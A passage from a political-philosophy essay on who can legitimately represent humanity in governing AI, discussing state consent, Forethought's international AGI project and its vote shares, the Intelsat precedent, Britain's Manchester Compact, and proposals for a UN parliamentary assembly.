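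Kratsios's division of labour leaves those rules to Americans. Australia's parliament can outlaw the intrusion and threaten OpenAI's business in Australia, but it cannot decide how the company tests agents in the United States. Sovereignty supports Australia's complaint at least as well as it supports America's freedom to regulate as it likes, since few things belong more plainly to a state than its own records. But requiring a state's consent protects it from rules it has not accepted much better than from the effects of decisions made elsewhere. If every government speaks only for its own citizens, the developer's home government ends up deciding for foreigners as well, without claiming to speak for them.

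Christiano answers that the world has some morally mandatory aims: keeping international security, protecting people from grave human rights violations, avoiding environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty and maintaining a decent system of trade. States have a duty to cooperate on these aims, and the requirement of consent mainly leaves them free to choose how. This freedom is useful because nobody knows for certain what works, and different countries and regions can try different arrangements. A state that refuses to join a treaty serving such an aim owes the others an adequate explanation. The explanation can be mistaken, as long as reasonable people could hold it. It is inadequate if it contradicts overwhelming scientific opinion, if it lets the state benefit from others' efforts without contributing, or if it blocks a workable solution by insisting on a different one. If the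 explanation is inadequate, other states may press the state to cooperate, and in some cases coerce it.

Writing in 2015, Christiano did not mention AI, although preventing the loss of control over powerful systems would fit easily under international security. By his standard, the American appeal to strategic competition is a poor explanation, because a state has to argue from the mandatory aims themselves or from a crushing or severely unfair burden. The argument that each country should write its own rules is stronger, because it resembles his case for experiment. Its supporters would still need to explain how separate national rules could stop an AI agent built in one country from entering a database in another. However, the United States has not yet refused anything of the kind Christiano had in mind, since the UN's AI bodies are voluntary and no treaty on frontier AI is open for signature.

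Besson's argument helps the Australians less. She replies to critics who worry about shared problems that the duty to follow a useful common rule comes before the exception, and that democracies can act for unselfish reasons. They can, but if one refuses for selfish reasons, the exception still seems to apply unless basic rights are at stake. Customary law offers a partial solution. It grows out of the general practice of states and binds even those that stay silent. A state is exempt only if it objects openly and persistently. If governments came to treat the control of AI agents abroad as an obligation, Australia could benefit even if the United States signed no treaty. The United States would have to keep objecting to stay exempt, and it has lately been willing to object.

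### Agreements between unequal parties

The founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s is Christiano's main example of what can go wrong even when every state agrees. Members of the existing trade agreement, the GATT, decided by consensus, so each had a veto. Developing countries did not want the new rules on intellectual property and services, or a weak deal on farm subsidies. The United States and the European Community, which together made up about half the world economy, threatened to leave the GATT and set it up again with the new rules. Poorer countries could accept the whole package or lose the gains of forty years of negotiation. They accepted and were better off than if they had got nothing, but most of the benefit went to rich countries. Christiano quotes the trade scholar Richard Steinberg, who cites models in which some developing countries lost income, at least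 in the short run.

Every government had consented, and nobody had used force or fraud. Christiano still thinks the process was unfair, because he holds that parties with more at stake in a decision should have more power over it. By a party's stakes he means the range of ways in which the possible outcomes, including no agreement, could affect its legitimate interests. In bargaining, the party that needs the agreement least tends to have more power, because it can most easily walk away. Between equals this often evens out, since people put less effort into what matters less to them. But rich states can care less about an agreement and still send large teams of experts, while a poor state may struggle to send a single delegate.

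He draws some rough principles from this. Other things being equal, a larger population means a larger stake. Wealth by itself does not increase a country's stake, but poverty may, because a modest gain from trade can determine whether a poor country can afford primary schools. He would also accept some extra inequality of power if the whole world needed it to reach good decisions efficiently.

The pattern could easily recur with AI. At a summit of partner countries in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, urged governments to see AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, and argued against trying to build every layer of the technology at home. He called the alternative "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This may be sound economics for Kenya, which could hardly afford to build everything itself, but it would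 also make Kenya more dependent on foreign suppliers. If the United States then offered its best models on condition that Kenya drop some restriction on how they behave, Kenya's parliament would be free to refuse but might not dare to. Kratsios spoke more warmly of national capacity and sovereign infrastructure in September, as Anadolu Ajansı reported, and these would strengthen Kenya's bargaining position if it could pay for them.

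Christiano proposes modest remedies. States can share information at conferences, which might have helped in the WTO talks, where poorer countries did not realise how weak the farm subsidy deal was. Open meetings with campaign groups present can embarrass powerful states into bargaining less hard. Above all, weak states can form coalitions. Rich countries broke up the earlier ones by winning over members one at a time with small concessions, but later coalitions held together better and got the rules on intellectual property softened. The Group of 77 could play a similar role on AI. But many of the poorest countries felt that trade coalitions dominated by India, China and Brazil did not represent them well, and they may feel the same about the Group of 77, which often speaks jointly with China.

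He admits that his principles are still too abstract to yield rules for negotiation. A government can tax and spend so that its citizens deal with each other on more equal terms, but no authority can do the same among states. Kenya's signature on an AI agreement would therefore show that its government preferred signing to being left out, but it would be weaker evidence that the agreement was fair to Kenyans.

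## The case for a small group of states acting on behalf of the rest

Kenya and the United States might need years to negotiate fair terms on AI, and 193 states might never manage it. Supporters of a coalition start from this problem and think a few governments with the necessary chips, money and engineers could agree fairly quickly on how to build the most powerful AI systems. They also expect that each member would stop the others from taking over. Everyone else would have little say in the decisions but would share in the benefits. The coalition would in effect be a trustee, holding power on behalf of others and required to use it for their benefit.

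The UN Security Council is a partial precedent, but every member state accepted its authority on joining the UN. Countries outside an AI coalition would not have agreed to its authority, at least at first, so the coalition's defenders argue that the alternatives are worse. If the coalition doesn't act, they say, one government or a handful of companies will decide for everyone, and fewer people will be able to stop them.

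This argument is strongest if time is short, and some officials believe it is. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this was highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) reproduced the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

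### A joint project to build AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan for such a coalition in unusual detail, down to the share of the project that each party would own. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, more cheaply than the relevant experts.

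The project's stated aim is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive uses. The project would thus act on humanity's behalf, but nine founding governments would largely interpret what benefits humanity. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as important, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so China could instead buy in as a non-founding member.

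Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The author sees two main gains. The developers would have a monopoly on AGI, so they could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking them. Sharing control among several governments would also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship and extend its rule to the rest of the world.

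Countries that stay outside can still be "in good standing" if they don't train models above a set threshold (initially 10²⁷ computing operations) without permission and don't attack members, including by cyberattack. In return they get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity, and a promise from members not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. The draft treaty in the note's appendix adds a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would exclude countries that refuse these terms from all AI-related trade.

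For Kenya, which trains no frontier models, these terms are probably better than anything it could get from a US project or a private company. But the members decide who is in good standing and what counts as a fair share. If Kenya's government thought the project had broken its promises, it would have to complain to those same members.

### Who could choose the alignment target

Unlike the UN's Global Dialogue, the project could decide what AI systems are for, since it would own the models. Forethought counts alignment targets as major decisions, along with when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Everything else needs only a simple majority of votes, so the United States, with 52%, could decide most questions alone.

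Votes follow equity. The eight other founders hold 15% between them, countries in good standing receive 10%, and non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Suppose that governments have bought all of this last portion and that every share carries a vote. Then:

- The United States can block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%.
- The nine founders together have 67%, which is a third of a percentage point more than they need. They can therefore pass a decision without a single outside vote, but only if they stay united. If the eight allies hold equal shares (just under 1.9% each), one dissenting ally is enough to force the rest to look for votes elsewhere.
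- Any four founders can block a decision by withholding their agreement, even if they have only 7.5% of the votes.
- All the other countries together have 33%, just short of the third they would need to block one.

The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population. Even if the rest of the world bought every share on offer, it could not block a target the founders agreed on.

These results change while shares remain unsold, and Forethought does not specify whether unsold shares count towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries are not members. The effect on the American share is large.

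| Shares that count as votes | United States | Eight other founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
| All except the unsold 23% | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| The founders' shares only | 77.6% | 22.4% | none |

If unsold shares don't count, the United States alone starts with more than two-thirds of the votes. It would lose that majority once other governments had bought a little over 1% of the equity, or about 11% if the shares for countries in good standing carry no votes. Sales to companies would not reduce its share of the votes, because companies can own shares in the project but cannot vote.

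During that period only the requirement that six founders approve would restrain Washington, and the draft treaty omits it. Its only threshold is two-thirds of the vote share. This may be an oversight, but under that text the United States could at first choose the alignment target alone. Even after every share had been sold, it could pass a target against the wishes of all eight allies if it won another 15% of the vote from outsiders. A drafter could fix both problems in two sentences by restoring the six-founder requirement and counting unsold shares as votes against.

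The draft treaty says, as an example, that members should require the AI's constitution, the document that describes how it should behave, to rule out loyalty to any single country or person. That is an excellent rule, but adopting it would be a major decision, which the United States could veto, and the United States is also the country most likely to win an AI's loyalty. It would be safer to write the rule into the treaty from the beginning. A veto also leaves the existing arrangements in place, so if the members could not agree on a target, the company doing the work would presumably keep the one it already had.

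Forethought's plan would restrain the United States through physical and technical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. The author concedes that Washington might well reject the switches. Without some safeguard of this kind, the allies' rights would depend on the United States continuing to honour them after it had AGI on its own territory.

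### What Intelsat did

Forethought borrowed much of this design from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory and influence in developing countries, but the telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which would have served mainly the rich countries that already made most of the calls. In 1962 Congress instead created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations.

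Within a month American officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays at the UN, and they wanted votes in proportion to each country's use of the network, while developing countries were likely to prefer one vote per country. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The first satellite was launched the following April, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

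Each member's share of the votes depended on its international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, partly because the formula also counted long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. The agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. But on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% from its partners. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these questions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block a launch indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

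The allies had accepted American control on condition that everyone would negotiate again later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT over several years and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. This is good evidence for the coalition's supporters, because a small group founded Intelsat on unequal terms, opened it to others and then made it fairer, and the leading power agreed to give up its majority.

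Intelsat also helped people who had no part in founding it. It had to charge poor countries the same prices as rich ones, so when competition lowered prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. But the founders' generosity depended on their interests. Once the Cold War ended and the rich countries had other suppliers, they lost their reasons for supporting Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001.

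Forethought acknowledges several differences between satellites and AGI. The profits from AGI could be vastly larger, which might make the founders more willing to share them. Its military uses matter more, so the United States may be less willing to share the technology itself. Governments paid for much of the early satellite research, while companies lead in AI. And the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, since it cannot yet replace the Dutch company ASML or Taiwan's TSMC in making advanced chips. That dependence would strengthen the allies' position, though it could also slow the negotiations.

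Two other differences matter more to the question of who speaks for humanity. Intelsat carried telephone calls and television programmes without deciding their content. Its members disagreed about orbits, contracts and money, and a country could use the satellites without adopting American opinions. The AGI project would have to decide what its models do when a user in Nairobi or Shanghai asks for help with a petition. Nine democracies might agree fairly easily that the model should help, partly because the governments most likely to object would be absent.

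The promise to renegotiate would also work differently for AGI than it did for satellites. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect a better deal later. A government with majority control of AGI might be stronger after five years, and Forethought notes that growing dominance could make the United States less willing to trade away future influence.

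### Acting for people who did not ask

The note describes the coalition's founding group as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but adds that this may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. The author thinks the coalition would be more feasible than a UN-led project, make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and run less risk of stalemate in the Security Council. It would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to a race or even a war.

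Buchanan and Keohane would take the defence seriously, because they ask whether any feasible alternative to an institution would be much better. If the alternative is the United States alone, nine governments are an improvement for everyone else, since an American president would need five other leaders before changing what the AI serves. But being better than the United States alone gives the nine no mandate from Kenyans, and their case for leaving people out depends on a forecast that no wider group could agree in time. India and Brazil are democracies too, and Forethought's reasons for choosing the founders (shared intelligence and chips) are unrelated to how well they represent anyone.

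China is the hardest problem. To remain in good standing, it would have to stop training frontier models unless the project gave permission, although its companies build some of the world's best. As a member, it would accept the same limit and could not block anything the founders agreed on. A Chinese government that took AGI seriously would probably refuse and race instead. The monopoly would then fail, and the breathing space that justified the arrangement would be lost. Forethought's trade ban might hurt China enough to change its mind, but it would also give China a reason to treat the project as an attack.

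Outsiders would bear risks too. The project would speed up AI development by paying for much larger training runs. The author would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it, including the ability to stop. Someone in Senegal might reasonably prefer to wait until researchers know how to make such systems obey, but under these rules her government could not stop the project from going ahead before then. The author also worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power, and has become more hesitant since writing the note. This is partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment, in which case a regulated private market would look better than a monopoly run by governments.

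There are also reasons to doubt that a coalition is feasible. President Trump called in September for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes as more hands-off than even Xi Jinping's. The note, however, offers its design for use after some event suddenly changes political opinion. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, similarly recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks for use in an AI crisis. That is sensible because leaders in a crisis tend to take whatever plan is ready, which is also a reason to settle the treatment of unsold shares beforehand.

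The United States joins coalitions that suit it. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with India and eight other countries, under an American initiative called Pax Silica (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea signed, and Germany and the Netherlands were due to follow, according to a Korean news report, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026). Seven of Forethought's nine founders were therefore in the group or about to join it. But its members promised only to keep sensitive technology from adversaries, not to share control of an AI system. The declaration shows that these governments can cooperate on security, but it is little evidence of whether they would act for anyone else.

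### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain is trying a looser kind of coalition. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). China, India and Brazil are full members, and Kenya is represented indirectly through the African Union.

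The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it away from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

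The Compact involves no joint laboratory, shares or votes on a model's constitution. Of the three powers over AI, it would mainly exercise the power to endorse values, though its checks and reporting duties could also limit what developers do if governments wrote them into law. Companies would still choose the alignment target. Under Forethought's plan, members would hand over far more and get far more control in return.

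Burnham also claims less for Britain than Forethought does for the founders of the AGI project. He told the committee that the UK has no "monopoly on the wisdom" and described its role as bringing others together. In September he had offered the General Assembly an "honest broker", according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report. The same report says more than 20 countries had joined a separate initiative by Norway and Finland for international control of AI. A broker doesn't need authority from the whole world, because the parties can reject what it proposes. This makes the Compact easier to defend than the AGI project, but less able to act when governments disagree.

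Small groups of states already act on behalf of the rest. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that in September the United States, which held the G20 presidency, was preparing to ask the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan observes that national governments often cite its language when they act at home. Krasodomski (2026) concludes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain has until the G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 to win it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law.

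Agreement on the guardrails would not settle who "we" refers to in the idea of an AI that does what we want. Burnham's answer is that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. That would exclude China, whose people cannot vote their government out, and Saudi Arabia, another G20 member. If "we" means every participating government, the Compact would ask AI to serve unelected governments as well as elected ones. If "we" means the public, someone would have to find out what the public wants.

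## The case that people, not states, should be represented

Cosmopolitans think that "we" has to mean the public. On their view individual people are what matters morally, and a government matters only through what it does for them. A sum of 193 governments is therefore not humanity, any more than a meeting of every company's managers would be the world's workforce. The argument goes roughly as follows:

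1. Every person's interests count equally, wherever that person lives.
2. States have no separate claim to a voice. As Besson and Martí, in *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation in International Organizations*, put it, delegates should represent peoples, not states in themselves.
3. Whoever speaks for humanity should therefore give each person's interests roughly equal weight.
4. A seat at the UN belongs to a government, so what reaches the meeting room is one view per country, usually that of whoever holds executive power.
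5. This leaves out some people's interests regularly, not just by accident.
6. So people need representatives whom governments do not choose or instruct.

Christiano is a cosmopolitan himself and accepts the first three steps. He and his critics disagree about how bad the distortion in step 5 is and whether any remedy would work better than improving existing states.

### Who drops out of the count

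A single national vote hides disagreement inside a country. The Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* (2021) gives the example of Brazil, whose one vote cannot express both the views of people in Brasília and those of communities in the Amazon. Suppose that 45% of the people in every country want AI models to help with petitions against the government, and that every government votes with its majority. The General Assembly would vote 193 to 0 against such help, and the result would not reflect the wishes of about 3.7 billion people. In practice, petitioners may be even worse off, because the government voting on their behalf is the one they are petitioning.

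Other people have no recognised state to speak for them. In 1946 the General Assembly listed 74 territories, mainly colonies, that belonged to eight of its members (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020, *The General Assembly*). Spain and Portugal argued for years that their colonies were overseas provinces. Decolonisation mostly solved this problem, and by 1969 the UN had grown from 51 members to 126. But Taiwan still has no seat, and Beijing claims to speak for the island's 23 million people, who elect their own government.

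People who are not yet born cannot vote. Álvarez (2016) argues in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that elections make national politics short-sighted and bias it against future generations, with climate change as his main example. The same could be true of AI if today's training choices shape the systems people use decades later. However, this is a fault of elections more than of states. Only living people would elect a world parliament too, so the unborn would need some other protection, such as an official whose job is to argue for them.

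Besson and Martí point out that when each state has one vote, the world's most vulnerable people can be outvoted even though they are a large majority of humanity. They tend to live in a few very populous countries, so the states that share their interests are a minority.

### Where Álvarez and Martí part from Christiano

Christiano relies on the consent of highly representative states, but the philosopher David Álvarez denies that a democratic state's consent is enough to make a rule legitimate for everyone it affects. He comes close to arguing that voters have too much control over their governments. A president negotiates a treaty, but a parliament usually has to ratify it, partly to stop the president from putting foreigners first. Members of parliament depend on local voters, which limits what even the most enlightened leader can concede. Foreigners who suffer from the result cannot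 vote against the politicians responsible. For example, Australians cannot vote against an American senator who rejects a rule on testing AI agents.

Álvarez's best evidence is that governments agreed to a foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income, and most rich democracies have missed it year after year. He concludes that how much a democracy's consent counts should depend partly on how it treats outsiders, and that international bodies need a chamber whose members look beyond their own nationality. If states refuse such reforms, he thinks citizens have the right to send a fair share of their taxes to global institutions instead. That goes too far, because a taxpayer with the opposite view of global justice could claim the same right, and democracies could hardly keep a budget.

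In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) concedes that democracies are biased against foreigners, calls the effects egregious and admits that his theory is incomplete. But he denies that democracies are biased by nature. Citizens already care about compatriots they will never meet, and concern for foreigners helped drive the protests against the Vietnam War. Some countries give well over 0.7% of national income in aid, and countries with strong welfare states seem to give more. This is a good reply, because democratic institutions themselves can't easily explain why some democracies neglect foreigners so much less than others.

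Christiano is less convincing about the extra chamber. He answers that the UN already has deliberative assemblies, including the General Assembly and the Security Council. But governments instruct the delegates in both, the arrangement Álvarez wants to avoid.

In *Política y bien común global*, the legal philosopher José Luis Martí (2012) argues that sovereign states cannot secure what all human beings need simply by agreeing with one another. Some goods, such as an end to tax havens, benefit most countries but not all, and the havens will never freely consent. Others, such as a stable climate, benefit everyone, but each state does best when the others do the work. Even when their interests coincide completely, states disagree in good faith about the solution.

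Defenders of consent reply that other states can bargain with reluctant ones or put pressure on them. Martí answers that calling the result consent is a euphemism when a blockade has produced it, and that there should be institutions that have to justify such coercion. This objection applies to Christiano, who would let other states judge when a refusal justifies pressure or coercion. A country that attracts AI developers with lax rules could profit much as a tax haven does, and under Christiano's system its rivals and customers would decide whether its excuses for refusing were reasonable.

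Martí's later chapter with Besson is more favourable to states. They agree with Christiano that states are still the most accountable representatives people have, but they deny that this gives each state a general right to veto a rule or exempt itself from it. They argue that states should be free to join an organisation, to leave it and to refuse a few fundamental obligations. On everything else, states should have an equal seat, voice and vote, and accept the majority's decision.

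Their example is the World Health Organization (WHO). If its assembly adopted a pandemic treaty that the United States disliked, the United States could now opt out. Under their proposal, it would have to accept the treaty or leave the WHO. The proposal gives states much less room to refuse than the exception for democracies that Besson had defended earlier. It also depends on members wanting to stay, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO. An AI organisation that lost the country with the leading developers would lose most of its purpose.

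### A parliament at the UN

The best-known remedy is a parliamentary assembly at the UN. The Global Governance Forum describes it as an advisory second chamber beside the General Assembly, with a say in decisions that directly affect people's welfare. People have discussed the idea since the UN was founded.

The General Assembly could create a UN parliamentary assembly without amending the Charter, because Article 22 lets it set up the subsidiary bodies it needs for its work, and no state has a veto there. An amendment would need ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Funding the new assembly from the UN's regular budget would still require a two-thirds vote. National parliaments could send some of their own members at first, which would avoid the need for a world election, and countries could move to direct elections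 when they were ready.

Allotting the seats is harder. If an assembly of 800 gave one seat to every ten million people, roughly half the UN's members would be too small to get one. If instead Saint Kitts and Nevis got one seat for its 50,000 people and every other country got seats in proportion, the assembly would have more than 160,000 members. The usual compromise is degressive proportionality, under which larger countries get more seats but fewer per head. In the European Parliament, which works this way, Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6, so a Maltese voter has nearly ten times the weight of a German one. A cosmopolitan can accept this to keep the chamber workable, but it departs from giving each person equal weight.

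Such an assembly could not have more power than the body that created it, so it would mostly make recommendations. On AI, it might question the UN's Scientific Panel, invite developers to give evidence and vote on whether models should help with lawful petitions. The 45% in the earlier example could then have nearly half the votes instead of none. Developers could ignore the result, as they can ignore the General Assembly. In discussing weighted voting, the Global Governance Forum says that making a parliament more representative does not make it more effective unless it has real authority, and this also applies to the proposed assembly.

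Lopez-Claros and colleagues want to turn the General Assembly itself into an elected body, which would require amending the UN Charter. National legislatures would choose its members for the first eight years, voters would choose at least half of them for the next eight, and after that voters would choose them all. Votes would be weighted by population, economic size and an equal share for each member state. Counting economic size is hard to reconcile with the cosmopolitan argument, since it would give Americans more influence than Kenyans for being richer.

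Besson and Martí think that a world parliament is not an option for now, although Martí wrote in 2012 that global democracy was possible and desirable. They propose that cities, regions and campaign groups represent people alongside states, with states keeping priority. A city government is often closer to its people than a national one, sometimes even in undemocratic countries. But cities would leave out rural people, and campaign groups are concentrated in some parts of the world and seldom answer to those they speak for.

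### Whether people want one

A poll in 101 countries, covering 90% of the world's population, asked people whether they would support or oppose "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". Democracy Without Borders' *Global public opinion on a world parliament* (2026) reports that 40% were in favour and 27% against. The other 33% were neutral, according to the UNPA Campaign's *Global survey reinforces case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2026). IPS's *Global Survey Finds Citizens back a World Parliament* (2026) reports that support was strongest in the Global South, especially sub-Saharan Africa, and among groups that national politics often under-represents.

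Democracy Without Borders, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for a world parliament, so the wording deserves some suspicion. Farrar (2026), who gives the sample as 117,000 people, objects in the blog post *Who wants a world Parliament?* that people might have answered differently if the question had said the parliament could overrule national governments. This is a fair objection to using the poll as support for a world legislature, but it matters less for an advisory assembly, which could not overrule anyone.

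Academic researchers found higher support for a more ambitious proposal, a democratic world government limited to global issues. In their survey experiment, support averaged 75% in countries that are partly free or not free, and was lower in free ones, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*. In the University of Oxford's *New research finds overwhelming worldwide public support*, Pauli, one of the researchers, attributes the general support to people's willingness to tackle climate change, war and poverty through stronger institutions. The researchers suggest that support is lower in free countries because people there may fear losing their democratic privileges. If so, many voters share Christiano's and Besson's worry about what a people with a working democracy would give up.

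However, few people seem to feel wronged by the present system. *Perceptions of a global democratic deficit* reports survey experiments on around 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. Most did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic, and they rated it as more democratic than developing democracies. They were more critical of world politics in general than of international organisations, and more critical of how decisions are made than of their results. People can consistently like the idea of a world parliament without thinking the UN is badly broken, but these findings suggest that their support for one may not be very deep.

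### What defenders of states reply

Many sceptics say that democracy needs a public that argues about the same things in the same places, and that the world has no such public. *Republicanismos deliberativos y democracia más allá del Estado* (Núñez Donald, 2023) surveys versions of this objection based on differences of language and culture, lack of trust between peoples, and the difficulty of following distant decisions. It also reports a reply by the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, who found that the democracies that arose between 1945 and 2009 had never met the conditions that sceptics demand of a global one. Other theorists drop the idea of a single world people and look for ways for many publics to challenge decisions that affect them. An advisory assembly needs much less common ground than a legislature, and its debates might help to create some.

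*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) makes the related objection that people in different countries do not depend on each other enough to need a common legal order. AI weakens this objection somewhat, because a decision by a Californian company can change what a user in Nairobi is allowed to ask its AI. Christiano's version is harder to answer. People who lose on one issue in a national democracy can hope to win on another, but an assembly that dealt only with AI would offer few such trades, so a group that lost on its main questions might lose permanently.

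Smaller countries would worry about the power of populous ones. The Global Governance Forum notes that the six largest countries have about as many people as the other 187 combined, and under strict proportionality India and China alone would hold more than a third of the seats. Degressive proportionality would reduce their share considerably. It also helps that members would vote as individuals. India's members would come from rival parties and often oppose one another, as German members do in the European Parliament.

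China's members probably would not vote independently of their government, and the proposal has no good solution to this. In a one-party state, the ruling party would control the members whether parliament sent them or voters elected them directly. Those members would vote together while members from democracies split, which would give their government more influence than its share of seats suggests. The assembly could admit only members who had won free elections, but that would exclude most of the people whose governments already fail to represent them. If it admitted members from every country, the government that already chooses Eritrea's UN representative would choose its assembly members too.

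## Whether a national delegate can represent humanity

A world parliament would take years to create, and at first it could only advise. In the meantime, national delegates do nearly all the negotiating about AI at the UN. Governments appoint and instruct these delegates, so anyone who hopes their agreements will express what humanity wants has to explain how a delegate can speak for anyone outside their own country.

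### Delegates and trustees

An instructed delegate votes as their government directs, while a trustee decides for themselves what would be best for the people they serve. Suppose Kenya's delegate becomes convinced during a debate that a rule her ministry opposes would be good for the world but slightly bad for Kenya. As an instructed delegate, she has to vote against it, and as a trustee for Kenyans she would probably do the same. She could vote in favour only if she were a trustee for humanity, and nobody has appointed her to that role.

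Besson and Martí argue in *No International Democratic Representation without Institution* that delegates and trustees both need authorisation from the people they represent, and that those people must keep real control over them afterwards. Delegates and trustees differ only in how much freedom they have while representing them. Elections are the usual means of control, though Besson and Martí consider them neither necessary nor sufficient. On their account, good judgement does not make someone a representative, and neither does claiming to represent people, resembling them or knowing more than they do.

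By this standard, no delegate represents humanity, because humanity has not appointed any and cannot dismiss one. Humanity also could not easily start appointing and dismissing delegates. In Besson and Martí's view, a people becomes able to act together through its institutions, as Kenyans do through their parliament and courts, and the world as a whole has no such institutions.

They want international organisations to represent the peoples of their member states directly, under those peoples' control. Hardly any do, apart from the European Union. International law treats an organisation much as private law treats a company, as a separate person that acts for its members. Because the members are states, the organisation answers to governments, and citizens find it hard to tell who decided what.

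### From the citizen to the joint text

Together, national delegates might still come close to representing humanity if each faithfully passed on what people at home wanted, but much of that is lost between citizens and their governments. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. V-Dem counts India, which has about 18% of the world's population, as an autocracy although its governments face competitive elections. Reclassifying India would lower the share to roughly 54%, so most people would still live under governments they could not easily vote out.

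Even democratic governments convey their citizens' views imperfectly. Besson and Martí point out that foreign affairs rarely decide elections, and that voters have few other ways to control ministers and diplomats. This is probably truer of AI at the UN than of most subjects. A Kenyan voter can find out her government's position on fuel prices far more easily than what its delegate said about the Scientific Panel. Unlike treaties, General Assembly resolutions are not ratified by parliaments. Stateless refugees have no government to convey their views at all.

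The last step, combining many national positions into one text, causes problems even if the earlier steps have worked. No delegate has instructions to weigh Kenyans' interests against Brazilians'. Instead, delegates trade concessions, and the bargaining is unequal in the same way that Christiano found in trade talks. Some governments also have AI industries or armies to protect, and Russia's delegates to the talks on autonomous weapons argue for their government's position however many other countries disagree.

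A defender of the UN can reply that a government need not be elected to know some of what its people need. Eritrea's rulers gain nothing from software that garbles medical advice in Tigrinya, and no dictator wants an AI system that nobody can control. On such subjects an unelected government may represent its people's interests quite well, even if only because those interests match its own. It represents them poorly where they might want protection from the government itself, as with surveillance or petitions. Joint texts therefore deserve more trust on translation and training than on the balance between free expression and public order.

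### Governments as trustees of humanity

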